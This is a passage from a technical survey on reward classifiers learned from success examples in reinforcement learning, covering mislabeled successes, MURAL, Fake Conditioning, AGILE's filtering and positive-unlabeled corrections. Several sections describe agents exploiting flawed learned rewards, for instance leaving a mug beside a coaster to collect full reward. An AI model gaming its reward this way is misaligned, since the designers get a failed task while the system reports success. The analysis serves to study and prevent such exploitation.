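These effects suggest a cycle. As the agent succeeds more often, successes make up more of the negatives, and their reward falls towards that of near misses. The policy then gets worse and produces more failures. As these failures enter the buffer, η falls and the score for success rises again, which encourages the agent to return to the task.

Experiments support parts of this account. Xu and Denil found that scores fell for expert demonstrations held out of GAIL's training data. Żołna and colleagues found that GAIL became unstable at high success rates and did better when they removed the agent's successes from the negatives. Because they changed only the training data, the improvement is good evidence that the false negatives cause the harm, but it doesn't show which of the mechanisms above is responsible. Neither paper reports the second half of the cycle,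 in which worse behavior restores the reward.

Recovery may be slow. If the buffer never discards anything, bringing η from 0.9 down to 0.45 takes as many new failures as the buffer already holds states. Memorization may not reverse at all. The ideal formula lowers the score of every success example, whether or not the classifier trained on it, but in Xu and Denil's GAIL run the training demonstrations kept their high scores while the held-out ones fell, which suggests overfitting. A network that has memorized its training examples can still identify the agent's states perfectly when the agent starts failing again, because those states don't match any memorized image, so the new failures need not change the network.

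### MURAL and the opposite failure

A retrained classifier can also give a poor reward before the agent has succeeded. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a maze in which the agent starts in the top left corner and the success examples lie in the bottom right. No training data lie between the states the agent has visited and the success examples, so the classifier can separate them perfectly with a sharp boundary anywhere in the gap. Every visited state then scores close to 0, so the reward doesn't guide the agent toward the success examples.

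The usual remedies are to penalize large network weights or to stop training the classifier early. Both make the classifier's boundary smoother, but the resulting reward may increase in the wrong direction. In Li and colleagues' comparison, VICE's reward was higher at places with a shorter straight-line distance to the goal, and the agent got stuck.

This early failure, unlike the fading described above, happens because the two groups are too easy to tell apart. The negatives contain no successes (η = 0), so every label is correct and correcting for successes among them can't help. Late in training, some labels are wrong and the groups have become hard to tell apart on any legitimate basis.

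MURAL replaces the ordinary classifier output with one based on *normalized maximum likelihood*. To score a state s, the exact method works as follows:

1. Add s to the training data with the label 1, train the classifier fully, and record the probability a that it gives to the label 1 for s.
2. Add s with the label 0 instead, train again, and record the probability b that it gives to the label 0.
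3. Use a/(a + b) as the reward.

If s is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can fit either label easily, so a and b are both near 1 and the reward is near 1/2. If s resembles many known negatives, the label 1 is hard to fit, so a is small and the reward is too. The reward is therefore higher for unfamiliar states than for familiar failures, which encourages the agent to explore.

Li and colleagues work out the reward exactly for a classifier that treats each state separately and learns nothing about one state from another. Let G be the number of times s appears among the success examples and N the number of times it appears among the negatives. With one more positive, the fraction of positives is (G + 1)/(N + G + 1), which gives a. With one more negative, the fraction of negatives is (N + 1)/(N + G + 1), which gives b. The reward is therefore

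(G + 1) / (N + G + 2).

For a state that isn't among the examples, the learned reward is 1/(N + 2), where N is the number of times the agent has visited it. The reward falls from 1/2 before the first visit to 1/3 after one visit and 1/10 after eight, much like the bonuses that other exploration methods give for rarely visited states.

The same formula lowers the reward for a success state as the agent keeps visiting it. A success state that appears ten times among the examples has a reward of 0.92 before the agent reaches it, 0.50 after ten visits and 0.10 after a hundred. Once its visits (N) outnumber its appearances among the examples (G), its reward is lower than that of a state that appears in neither set. If every visit counted, an agent that had mastered the task would eventually get more reward by leaving the success state for unfamiliar ones.

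MURAL's sampling limits this decay. It draws m success examples and m visited states, so N can't exceed m however long training lasts. On average, G is m·p(s) and N is m·u(s). As m grows, the reward approaches p(s)/(p(s) + u(s)), which is the naive classifier's formula. Normalized maximum likelihood changes the reward mainly where data are scarce and doesn't stop it from fading late in training.

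With m = 100 and η = 0.9, for instance, the average counts in the mug example give a reward of 0.52 for "on", 0.43 for "near" and 0.50 for a state that appears in neither pool, so success is rewarded only slightly more than an unseen state. If the handle always points left, the reward for "on, handle left" is 0.36, well below the 0.50 for an unseen state.

These figures describe a classifier that learns each state separately. A neural network generalizes, so states that resemble the success examples can receive high scores before the agent reaches them. Training the network twice for every state, once with each label, would be far too slow. MURAL therefore uses meta-learning to find initial weights from which a single gradient step per label approximates the full training.

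Li and colleagues tested this in simulation on two mazes, three robot-arm tasks, a four-legged walker and a robotic hand, with five runs each. MURAL learned faster than VICE and often finished ahead of most earlier methods, so the decay for repeated success evidently did not prevent learning on these tasks. The agent also did not just seek novelty. In the exploration analysis, it had covered only about 70% of the possible states by the end, and a version that used the classifier only as a novelty bonus did poorly. The classifier received the full simulator state for most tasks and only the object's position for the hand, so the experiments provide little evidence about memorized camera images.

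Rewarding unfamiliar states also helped in a two-sided maze where Li and colleagues left some of the rewarded places out of the success examples. The agent trained with VICE went only towards the places in the examples, while the one trained with MURAL also found the others and collected more reward.

### Is a score of 1/2 the goal?

So far, labeling a success 0 has counted as an error. In GAIL and VICE, however, 1 means "from the examples" and 0 means "from the agent", so every label is correct. The classifier compares how common a state is among the examples and among the agent's states, and D/(1 − D) equals the density ratio p(s)/u(s).

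Averaged over the agent's own states, the reward log D − log(1−D) equals the average of log(p/u), which is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of u from p. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are equal, so the agent has to make its states match the examples to maximize the reward. Once they match, D is 1/2 everywhere and every state has the same reward, because there is nothing left to improve. On this reading, a fading contrast between the examples and the agent's states is a sign that training is working.

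*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) supports this with a proof that the best solution is reached if and only if the two distributions are equal. Ho and Ermon apply the idea to imitation. Their classifier's best achievable score is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, and the policy learns to reduce it. VICE's derivation, described earlier, has the same aim.

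The result still holds when the discriminator is trained on something similar to a replay buffer. *Fictitious GAN* (2018) trains the discriminator against a mixture of earlier generators and arrives at the same formula and the same end point of 1/2. In that case, it is the mixture that matches the data. For an agent, the buffer as a whole would have to match the examples, which isn't possible while it still contains early failures.

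At the end point, the policy is good but the learned reward is useless. If the classifier's output D is 1/2 everywhere, a new agent trained on a frozen copy of the classifier would learn nothing. Even the original agent keeps its good policy only because the classifier keeps retraining. If the agent drifts away from one kind of success, that kind becomes rarer in u, the distribution of states it visits, and the classifier scores it higher. Anyone who wants to reuse a frozen classifier, or read its output as the probability of success, needs an estimate that stays high for successes, so the successes among the visited states shouldn't be labeled as negatives.

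Matching the success examples and succeeding at the task can also lead to different policies. If success is visible in the state and the agent can match the examples exactly, then matching them means succeeding every time. But an agent that always leaves the handle pointing left also succeeds every time, even though it doesn't match the examples, where the handle sometimes points elsewhere.

The difference can lower the agent's success rate. Suppose that the camera is perfect and the classifier judges only the final state. The agent never fails when it turns the handle left, but knocks the mug off the coaster in half of its attempts to turn it right. A user who only wants the mug on the coaster would have it turn left every time. An agent that minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead tries to turn the handle right in about 41% of its episodes, and so fails in about 21%. At that point,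 both choices earn the same average reward under −log(1−D), about 0.62. Whether the two aims conflict can depend on the form of the reward. With log D as the reward, the ideal agent would turn left every time, because a recognizable failure has D = 0 and therefore a reward of negative infinity.

Matching can also hide failures. The original crude camera shows one success example in ten as "near". An agent that moves its arm out of the way could make all its successes look like "on", and leave the mug beside the coaster in one episode out of ten. The camera would then show 90% "on" and 10% "near", as in the examples. D would be 1/2 everywhere, so the agent would get the same reward for failing as for succeeding.

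For VICE, an exact match is usually out of reach anyway. The agent has to pass through states that no success example shows. If the classifier judges all these states, the agent gets closest to the examples by reaching a success quickly and staying there, which is also what a success classifier would reward. The aims then differ mainly over which successes the agent should produce, and in what proportions. (VICE's theory also covers goals that apply only at a given time, where the agent needs to match the examples only at that time.)

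Exact matching isn't practical for GAIL either. Ho and Ermon point out that with a finite set of demonstrations, it would forbid every state and action the expert didn't show. They therefore use an approximate match, which depends on the classifier generalizing sensibly from the demonstrations. Memorization undermines this generalization on either reading of the labels.

Matching does have the advantage that a false positive loses its high score once the agent exploits it, as in the earlier example of the mug left beside the coaster. Correcting the labels can easily remove this advantage. The naive classifier lowers the scores of frequently visited states whether or not they are successes, so a correction has to keep the scores of successes high without doing the same for false positives.

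## How much do mislabeled successes cost, and can they be filtered out?

The most direct correction is to remove the agent's successes from the negatives before training the classifier. If you knew exactly which ones to remove, the improvement would also show how much harm the wrong labels had done. Żołna and colleagues ran this test in BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent follows written instructions and sees only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it.

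### Oracle Filtering

The main experiments cover three levels of BabyAI. GoToLocal has instructions such as "go to the yellow key". In PickupLoc, the instruction can also include the object's location at the start of the episode, as in "pick up a box in front of you". In PutNextLocal, the agent has to put one object next to another, such as the green ball next to the red key.

*Oracle Filtering* starts from the version of GAIL described earlier, in which the discriminator judges a whole episode and the agent gets its reward at the last step. Its only change is to use the environment's true reward to find the agent's successful episodes and delete them from the negatives. The agent never receives the true reward, so any improvement has to come through a better discriminator.

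To decide how many demonstrations to use, Żołna and colleagues first tried behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions directly. It needed 125,000 demonstrations to pass 99% success on GoToLocal, 354,000 on PickupLoc and 250,000 on PutNextLocal. For each task, they then trained GAIL with the full number, an eighth of it, and a sixty-fourth of it (about 2,000 to 5,500 demonstrations, depending on the task). The table gives average success rates over three random seeds. Each run ended after ten evaluations at 99% or after 48 hours.

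| Task | GAIL, 1/64 | Oracle, 1/64 | GAIL, 1/8 | Oracle, 1/8 | GAIL, all | Oracle, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 52.3% | 99.5% | 86.6% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| PickupLoc | 60.4% | 98.2% | 90.4% | 99.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| PutNextLocal | 26.9% | 66.7% | 80.8% | 93.1% | 94.9% | 97.4% |

The wrong labels lower performance by 38 to 47 percentage points with the smallest sets and by 1 to 2.5 with the full sets. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since an agent at 98.7% has little left to gain. But the fading of an ideal classifier's scores doesn't easily explain the size of the gap at 1/64, because that fading depends on η and not on the number of demonstrations. If half the stored episodes are successes, an ideal classifier still gives a recognizable success a reward of about 1.1 and a recognizable failure 0, which is plenty to learn from. Memorization fits the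 pattern better, because a network can memorize 2,000 demonstrations much more easily than 125,000.

With Oracle Filtering, the agent reached 93.1% on PutNextLocal with an eighth of the demonstrations and 97.4% with the full set. Żołna and colleagues count a task as solved above 99%, so these figures don't quite support their statement that Oracle Filtering solved every level with an eighth of the demonstrations. Something other than wrong labels limited the agent on PutNextLocal.

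The problem also arises when there is only one instruction. On GoToRedBall, where the agent always has to go to a red ball, GAIL reached 78.5% and Oracle Filtering 99.7% with the smallest set. With the full set, they reached 99.4% and 99.8%.

All of these tasks take place in a single simulated room, and even the smallest set has about 2,000 demonstrations, whereas a user might have only 80 photographs of a mug. If the harm from mislabeled successes comes mainly from memorization, it could be greater for that user, but we can't use BabyAI to estimate by how much.

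Żołna and colleagues point out that Oracle Filtering is only a diagnostic tool, because it requires knowing whether each episode succeeded. Anyone with that information could use it to reward the agent directly.

A recent method for language models does have this information, but uses it to remove failures from the negatives instead of successes. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a model with a verifier, which checks whether an answer is correct, and a discriminator, which compares the model's answers with human ones. Only answers that pass the verifier become negatives. This makes sense because the verifier already checks correctness, so the discriminator only has to measure how closely a correct answer resembles a human's. A label of 0 means only that the model wrote the answer, so successes among the negatives aren't errors, just as they aren't on the matching view of GAIL.

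### Fake Conditioning and the Done Detector

Żołna and colleagues also propose a method that works without the true reward. Suppose the robot in the mug example can follow two instructions, "put the mug on the coaster" and "put the mug on the tray". An episode that ends with the mug on the coaster is a success under the first instruction and a failure under the second. If the classifier takes the instruction as an input, it can be trained on this episode paired with the second instruction and labeled 0. That label stays correct however good the agent becomes.

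*Fake Conditioning* replaces the instruction for each of the agent's stored episodes with a different one, drawn at random from those in the demonstrations, and uses the pair as a negative. The positives are still expert demonstrations with their real instructions. The policy always acts on the real instruction, since the fake ones are used only to train the classifier. A variant applies the same swap to the expert's episodes and uses no agent data. A few wrong labels may remain in either version, because one episode can satisfy two instructions.

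Swapping instructions creates two problems. If a random instruction mentions an object that isn't in the room, the classifier can recognize the pair as fake from the first frame and ignore what the agent did. The classifier also no longer trains on the agent's failures at the instruction it was actually following, which are the examples that prevent exploitation.

The *Done Detector* is a second classifier that addresses the first problem. Its positives are complete demonstrations and its negatives are demonstrations cut off before the end, both paired with the correct instruction. To tell them apart, it has to learn what a finished task looks like. Its labels don't depend on the agent, so they stay correct throughout training. The agent's reward is the average of the two classifiers' rewards.

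The table shows success rates with 1/64 of the demonstrations.

| Method | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| Oracle Filtering | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Fake Conditioning, agent episodes | 90.3% | 89.5% | 91.4% |
| The same, with Done Detector | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| Fake Conditioning, expert episodes | 89.0% | 72.5% | 91.0% |
| The same, with Done Detector | 99.4% | 93.1% | 96.9% |

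On PutNextLocal, Fake Conditioning with the Done Detector reached 98.2%, compared with 66.7% for the oracle. The oracle already removes every false negative, so the method must have another benefit. The Done Detector can't fully account for it, because Fake Conditioning alone reached 91.4%. The most likely explanation is that fake instructions supply useful negatives that the oracle lacks, namely competent attempts at the wrong task. For example, putting the ball next to the key and putting the key next to the ball end in similar scenes. When one scene is paired with the other's instruction as a negative, the classifier has to learn the difference. Combining the oracle with fake instructions would separate the two benefits, but Żołna and colleagues don't report testing this.

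In the same experiments, Żołna and colleagues also tested an extra classifier that compares the agent's episodes with the expert's while the instruction is blanked out. Its negatives again include the agent's successes. When they added its reward to Fake Conditioning, success on PutNextLocal fell from 91.4% to 59.4% with the smallest set of demonstrations, but hardly changed with the larger sets. Reintroducing false negatives was therefore harmful again, mainly when demonstrations were scarce.

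With the full set of demonstrations, the variant that uses only expert episodes reached 53.1% on PutNextLocal, compared with 94.9% for ordinary GAIL. Żołna and colleagues attribute the gap to the agent exploiting a classifier that had never trained on agent behavior. Adding the Done Detector raised the figure to 99.6%. The labels were almost certainly all correct in both cases, so correct labels are not enough if the negatives don't cover what the agent does.

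The method also depends on a special action, unrelated to the labels, that lets the agent declare the task done and end the episode. Every method in the comparison uses this action. Without it, Fake Conditioning with the Done Detector fell from 99.6% to 15.9% on PutNextLocal, using an eighth of the demonstrations.

Fake Conditioning requires several goals, positive examples for each, and a policy and classifier that take the goal as an input. A task with only one goal has no wrong instruction to swap in. Żołna and colleagues get around this by embedding the task in a larger one. They trained an agent on GoToLocal and tested it on GoToRedBall, where it reached 98.9% with the smallest set of demonstrations, even though few of them involved red balls. This approach still requires examples for the other goals, so a user who has only photographs of a mug on a coaster would first have to collect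 photographs of other goals.

### Wrong instructions in later robot learning

Several later projects build negatives in the same way, though usually because their data contains few failures rather than because the agent's successes contaminate it. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021) trains a reward classifier on the first and last images of robot episodes, and takes some of its negatives from episodes with different instructions. Two instructions can describe the same task in different words, so some of these negatives are really successes. The paper acknowledges this but reports that the reward was still effective.

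*RoboReward* uses methods similar to both ideas from BabyAI. Its dataset pairs videos of successful robot episodes with instructions they don't satisfy, and includes the same videos cut short. Another model checks each example before it enters the training data. The reward model predicts a progress score from 1 to 5. When trained on both kinds of artificial negative, the smaller of its two models had an average error of 0.845 points. The error rose to 1.075 without the shortened videos and to 1.450 without either kind.

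On real attempts by robot policies, which include natural failures, the artificial negatives made almost no difference to the error, which was 0.806 with both kinds and 0.797 with neither. The improvement came from the rest of the test set, much of which is artificial negatives made the same way but verified by people.

On a real robot, training with the larger model as the reward raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer, in 20 trials each. With rewards from a person, success reached 75% and 90%. The experiment didn't include a reward model trained without the artificial negatives, so it can't show how much those negatives contributed.

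Random wrong instructions may also be too easy as negatives. The larger RoboReward model had trained on them, but when *CriticHack* tested it on videos of a robot opening one of several drawers, it failed to match the drawer to the instruction. Under "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer scored 4.91 on average and attempts that opened the top one scored 4.83. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) also notes that artificial negatives underrepresent subtle errors in how well or how safely a robot does a task.

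Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) choose their wrong instructions more carefully in *CounterAlign*. They train a policy that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, using only recorded demonstrations. Some negative examples pair the expert's actions with an instruction that is moderately similar to the real one. When they replace both the instruction and the actions, the new pair may be valid by accident, so they treat it as unlabeled and use a positive-unlabeled loss.

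The benefit was modest. Averaged over the 16 simulated test settings, with 100 trials in each, copying the demonstrations gave 58.0% success. Reinforcement learning without any swapped examples gave 61.9%, adding swapped negatives gave 63.1%, and the complete method gave 64.9%. The 1.2-point gain from adding swapped negatives is about what chance could produce with this many trials. These policies never collected new episodes, so the experiment doesn't test whether wrong instructions help once an agent starts to succeed. BabyAI is still the main evidence on that.

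### AGILE: dropping the highest-scored states

If there is only one goal and no oracle, the agent's visited states can still be filtered by using the classifier's own scores to guess which are successes. Bahdanau and colleagues do this in AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples). Before each training step, AGILE scores a batch of visited states with the current classifier, discards those with the highest scores as probable successes, and uses the rest as negatives. The fraction it keeps is the *anticipated negative rate*, ρ. With ρ = 25%, it has to score 512 visited states to get 128 negatives. If ρ is 100%, it discards nothing and trains the naive classifier.

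The right ρ depends on η, the share of visited states that are successes. If the classifier ranks every success above every failure, setting ρ to 1 − η removes all the successes and no failures. A larger ρ leaves some successes among the negatives, while a smaller ρ also discards failures, starting with those that look most like success. The table shows both errors.

| η | ρ = 100% | ρ = 50% | ρ = 25% |
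|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% of labels wrong; 0% of failures lost | 0% wrong; 50% lost | 0% wrong; 75% lost |
| 0.4 | 40% wrong; 0% lost | 0% wrong; 17% lost | 0% wrong; 58% lost |
| 0.7 | 70% wrong; 0% lost | 40% wrong; 0% lost | 0% wrong; 17% lost |
| 0.9 | 90% wrong; 0% lost | 80% wrong; 0% lost | 60% wrong; 0% lost |

No fixed value of ρ works well throughout training. A large ρ makes full use of the early failures but leaves many wrong labels later, while a small ρ leaves fewer wrong labels but makes less use of the early failures.

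This matches what Bahdanau and colleagues found in GridLU, a 5 × 5 grid world where an agent moves colored blocks to satisfy instructions such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. They used 990 instructions and ran each experiment five times. With ρ = 25%, the agent reached 99.5% success. With larger values of ρ, it learned faster at first, but its performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps. The same learning algorithm reached 99.9% when trained on the true reward and an extra task that helped it learn from rare rewards.

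AGILE uses the threshold reward, which an ideal classifier would keep unchanged as the agent improved, so the decline at larger values of ρ is evidence that real training departs from the ideal. When ρ was too large, more failures earned a reward, possibly because the classifier's score for near misses rises as the agent makes fewer of them, as in the mug example, until some cross the threshold. Rejections of real successes, the error one might expect wrong labels to cause, stayed below 3% of rewards throughout.

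False positives were also common over the first 20 million steps, at 20% to 50% depending on ρ. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these early errors helped by giving the agent some reward for partial success. The agent did learn faster than one trained on the true reward without the extra training task.

AGILE's classifier remained useful after training, unlike one that ends up giving every state a score of 1/2. Bahdanau and colleagues tested this by making all the red squares in GridLU immovable, which cut success on instructions involving a red square from 98% to 52%. They then froze the classifier and continued training the policy on its rewards. Success rose to 69.3%, recovering a little over a third of the loss. The classifier still distinguished success from failure well enough to train the agent to do tasks in new ways, although the test didn't change what success looks like.

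These results are hard to apply to a robot for two reasons. The agent reached its best performance with about 130,000 examples of success, and only about 60% with 8,000. Bahdanau and colleagues also recommend tuning ρ separately for each task, which requires measuring true success for at least a few training runs.

### Actor early stopping

Another way to keep successes out of the negatives is to end each episode soon after the agent appears to have succeeded, so that it collects fewer successful states. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) does this with *actor early stopping*, which restarts the episode once the discriminator's score has been above that episode's median for ten steps in a row.

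Suppose the robot puts the mug on the coaster at step 60 of a 200-step episode and leaves it there. Without early stopping, 140 of the 200 states are successes, or 70%. If the episode ends ten steps after the mug is placed, about 10 of the 70 states are successes, or 14%. Success is then still much more common in the examples than in the agent's data, so the discriminator can still use it to distinguish the two.

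The rule doesn't detect success, and it can also end an attempt that is still making progress, because a steadily rising score is always above its own median. Żołna, Reed and colleagues compared the rule with two alternatives on three tasks for a simulated robot arm: lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it on another cube. Stopping according to the true reward worked best, but stopping according to the discriminator's score also reached human performance on all three tasks. Stopping after a fixed number of steps could work very well, but the best number differed between tasks.

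GAIL with early stopping failed completely at a harder task, insertion, and struggled when two irrelevant blocks were added to the lifting task. With the extra blocks, its best average reward in the first 12 hours of training was about 30 out of a possible 200, compared with about 165 without them. The discriminator had memorized where the extra blocks were in the 100 demonstrations. It scored those demonstrations close to 1 but scored 25 new ones below 0.5.

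So keeping successes out of the negatives doesn't prevent memorization when expert and agent images differ in some irrelevant way from the start of the episode. The full method adds a constraint that discourages the discriminator from distinguishing the first ten frames of an expert episode from those of an agent episode. Almost nothing has happened by then, so any difference between them is irrelevant to the task. With this constraint, the reward on the lifting task with extra blocks rose to about 180.

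### What score-based filters throw away

AGILE and actor early stopping both treat a high score as a sign of success. But a high score can also be a false positive, and the filter then keeps out negatives that could help correct the classifier's error. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge part of this risk, warning that too small a ρ may remove the most informative negatives.

In the mug example with η = 0.4, 100 visited states include 39 that look "on the coaster", 31 "near" and 30 "far", and the classifier ranks them in that order. With ρ = 60%, the right value for this η, AGILE discards the 39 "on" states and one "near" state. The remaining negatives are half "near" and half "far", so D for "near" is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, close to the 0.18 that correct labels would give.

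With ρ = 25%, AGILE discards all the "on" states, all the "near" states and five of the "far" ones. No "near" states remain among the negatives, but one success example in ten still looks "near", so the score for "near" rises to 1. The agent can now collect the full reward by leaving the mug beside the coaster.

Retraining would normally correct this exploitation as "near" states accumulated in the buffer. With the filter, none of them becomes a negative until the highest-scored states make up more than 75% of the buffer. An agent that spends 30% of each episode moving the mug into place would never reach that point. Retraining therefore corrects exploitation late or not at all when ρ is small.

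This problem evidently didn't arise in GridLU with ρ = 25%, since the classifier's accuracy peaked at 99.5%. The whole grid is visible, and a block either is or isn't in the right cell. On a real robot, where an arm can hide the coaster's edge, successes and near misses overlap much more. Actor early stopping has a milder form of this risk, because at least ten steps of each high-scoring failure still enter the buffer.

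Accepting more false positives to remove false negatives may be a bad trade. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) used simulated reward models with known errors to study agents that earn extra reward for following instructions. It compared them with an agent that got no such reward, treated as the extreme case in which the model misses every success, and concluded that rewarding failures does more harm than failing to reward successes. The result is only a rough guide here, because those errors were built into the reward model from the start, while AGILE's depend on what the agent does.

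AGILE discards the kind of states that Singh and colleagues show to a person, who can tell the successes from the false positives. AGILE has only the score, so it discards both.

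## How does positive-unlabeled learning correct the classifier?

Positive-unlabeled learning keeps every visited state in the training data, uses the mixture equation to calculate how much of the loss comes from successes, and subtracts that amount. Unlike AGILE and actor early stopping, it doesn't require guessing which visited states are successes.

In the mug example with η = 0.4, 100 visited states include 39 that look "on the coaster", 31 "near" and 30 "far". If 40 of the 100 are successes, and the agent's successes look like the success examples, then about 36 of the 40 look "on" and 4 look "near". Subtracting these leaves the 60 failures, of which about 3 look "on", 27 "near" and 30 "far". This describes the failures as a group, which is enough to compute a training loss without identifying which individual states are failures.

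### Subtracting the successes from the loss

The mixture equation rearranges to (1 − η) n(s) = u(s) − η p(s). Multiplying both sides by −log(1−D(s)), the loss for a state labeled 0, and adding up over all states gives

(1 − η) E_n[−log(1−D)] = E_u[−log(1−D)] − η E_p[−log(1−D)].

The left side is the loss on failures, which nobody can compute directly. The right side is the loss on visited states labeled as failures, minus η times the loss on success examples labeled as failures, and samples of both are at hand. Adding the loss on successes gives the full *PU risk* (a risk is an expected loss):

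R = η E_p[−log D] + E_u[−log(1−D)] − η E_p[−log(1−D)].

Each success example now appears twice, once as a positive and once as a negative whose loss is subtracted. This estimate of R is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many random samples equals the risk that true labels would give.

In *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014) rewrote the error rate as 2η times the share of successes the classifier rejects, plus the share of unlabeled examples it accepts, minus η. A team could therefore train an ordinary classifier to separate positives from unlabeled examples, as long as it weighted the positives correctly. But this works only if the loss for labeling an example 1 and the loss for labeling it 0 add up to a constant.

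The hinge loss, which is standard in support vector machines, lacks this symmetry, so it leaves an extra penalty that grows with η. Du Plessis and colleagues compared it with a symmetric loss on handwritten digits, using 0s as positives and 7s as negatives. At η = 0.9, the hinge loss gave an error rate of 9.92% because the classifier classified every digit as a 0. The symmetric loss gave 1.78%.

*Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015), by the same three researchers, removed the restriction. Its method subtracts the extra term explicitly, as in the formula for R above, so the estimate is unbiased for other losses too. For some losses, including cross-entropy, the usual choice for success classifiers, the resulting problem is convex when the classifier is linear in its parameters. Training can then reliably find the best solution, which is not guaranteed for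 neural networks.

### What the corrected classifier outputs

Let η′ be the value of the class prior that the method assumes. A state s then contributes

−η′p(s) log D(s) − (u(s) − η′p(s)) log(1−D(s))

to the risk. Wherever η′p(s)/u(s) is at most 1, the minimum is at

D(s) = η′p(s)/u(s).

If η′ equals the true η, this is Bayes' rule, and D(s) is the fraction of visits to s that are successes. In the mug example with η′ = η = 0.4, D is 0.36/0.39 = 0.923 for "on", 0.04/0.31 = 0.129 for "near" and 0 for "far". The naive classifier gave 0.698 for "on" and 0.244 for "near".

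The average of D over the visited states is then η′, because weighting η′p(s)/u(s) by u(s) gives η′p(s), and p(s) sums to 1. So the assumed prior determines the classifier's average output, regardless of what the agent has achieved. In states where η′p(s) is greater than u(s), the second coefficient is negative and the loss falls without limit as D approaches 1.

The next table shows what happens as the agent improves, assuming that η′ always matches η. As before, each gap is the difference in reward between "on" and "near".

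| η | D, "on" | D, "near" | Gap in log D | Gap in −log(1−D) | Gap in log D − log(1−D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.024 | 3.32 | 1.07 | 4.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.923 | 0.129 | 1.97 | 2.43 | 4.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.994 | 0.667 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 4.39 |

The correction's effect depends on the form of the reward. With −log(1−D), it raises the gap at η = 0.9 from the naive classifier's 0.19 to 4.00. With log D − log(1−D), the corrected gap is 4.39 at every η, because the corrected odds are η/(1−η) times p(s)/n(s), and η/(1−η) cancels when two states are compared. With log D, the gap still shrinks as η rises. The logarithm of η′p(s)/u(s) is log(p(s)/u(s)) plus a constant, so a corrected log D gives the same gaps as VICE's reward with an ideal naive classifier.

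The correction makes the threshold reward less stable. The naive classifier's score for "near" stays below 0.5 at every η, but the corrected score passes 0.5 once η exceeds 0.82. The corrected score is accurate, because above that η most "near" states really are successes that the arm hides, but an agent could collect the reward by leaving the mug beside the coaster. The score for "on" stays below 0.5 until η reaches 0.05. A threshold of 0.85 would separate "near" from "on" for any η between 0.24 and 0.96.

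The corrected classifier still lowers the score of a false positive that the agent exploits. Suppose the agent leaves the mug beside the coaster so often that 70% of visited states look "near", while η′ stays at 0.4. The score for "near" falls to 0.4 × 0.1/0.7, or about 0.06, whereas AGILE's filter could raise it to 1.

### Correcting the odds after training

A team can apply the same correction to a trained naive classifier without retraining it. With equal numbers of success examples and visited states, the ideal naive classifier has odds D/(1−D) = p(s)/u(s). Multiplying these odds by η gives the corrected probability, ηp(s)/u(s). For "on", the odds are 0.698/0.302, or about 2.31, and multiplying by η = 0.4 gives about 0.92. For "near", the odds are 0.323 and the corrected probability is 0.129. If training used k visited states for every success example, the factor is kη instead of η.

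The product is a probability, but an imperfect classifier's estimate of it can exceed 1, so the estimate has to be capped. The correction also needs a classifier whose odds are roughly right. A network that has memorized its 80 photographs assigns odds close to 0 to the agent's successes, and those odds are still close to 0 after being multiplied by 0.4.

Elkan and Noto (2008) proposed a similar-looking correction for a different kind of data, a single sample in which a random subset of the positives is labeled. Suppose a robot visits 1,000 states, 400 of them successes, and a person labels a random 100 of the successes. A classifier trained to separate labeled from unlabeled states would learn 90/390, or 0.231, for "on" and 10/310, or 0.032, for "near". Because only a quarter of the successes are labeled, each value is a quarter of the true probability of success, and dividing by 0.25 gives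 0.923 and 0.129 again.

Dividing the naive scores by a constant doesn't work when the user supplies the success examples separately. The naive scores of 0.698 and 0.244 differ by a factor of 2.9, while the true probabilities differ by a factor of 7.2, so no single divisor can correct both scores. The correction has to be applied to the odds instead.

In *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021), Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov build the factor into the training weights. Their method, *recursive classification of examples*, trains a classifier to predict whether the agent will succeed at some later step. In theory, positives get a weight equal to the overall probability of future success and negatives get a weight of 1, which makes the classifier's odds equal to the probability of future success. Applying the same weights to a classifier of the current state gives D = ηp/(ηp + u). In the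 mug example, D is then 0.48 for "on" and 0.114 for "near", and the odds are again 0.923 and 0.129. D never exceeds 1/2, so an agent given a reward of 1 only when D > 0.5 would never receive it.

The finished algorithm doesn't need to estimate that weight. It gives success examples a weight of 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, and learns the rest from its own prediction at the next step. The odds derived from its loss are too large by a common factor, but this doesn't change which action scores highest. Ranking actions therefore doesn't require η, though using −log(1−D) as a reward does, because the size of the score then matters.

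### Why a neural network breaks the estimate

The network computes the log-odds, z = log(D/(1−D)), before converting them into the probability D. Under the naive loss, each success example pushes its z up with strength 1 − D, which shrinks as the classifier becomes confident, and each visited state pushes its z down with strength D.

Under the PU risk, the upward push on a success example is the sum of η(1 − D), from its role as a positive, and ηD, from the subtracted term. This sum is η, whatever D is. Visited states still push downward with strength D. The upward and downward pushes balance when ηp(s) = D(s)u(s), which again gives the ideal output.

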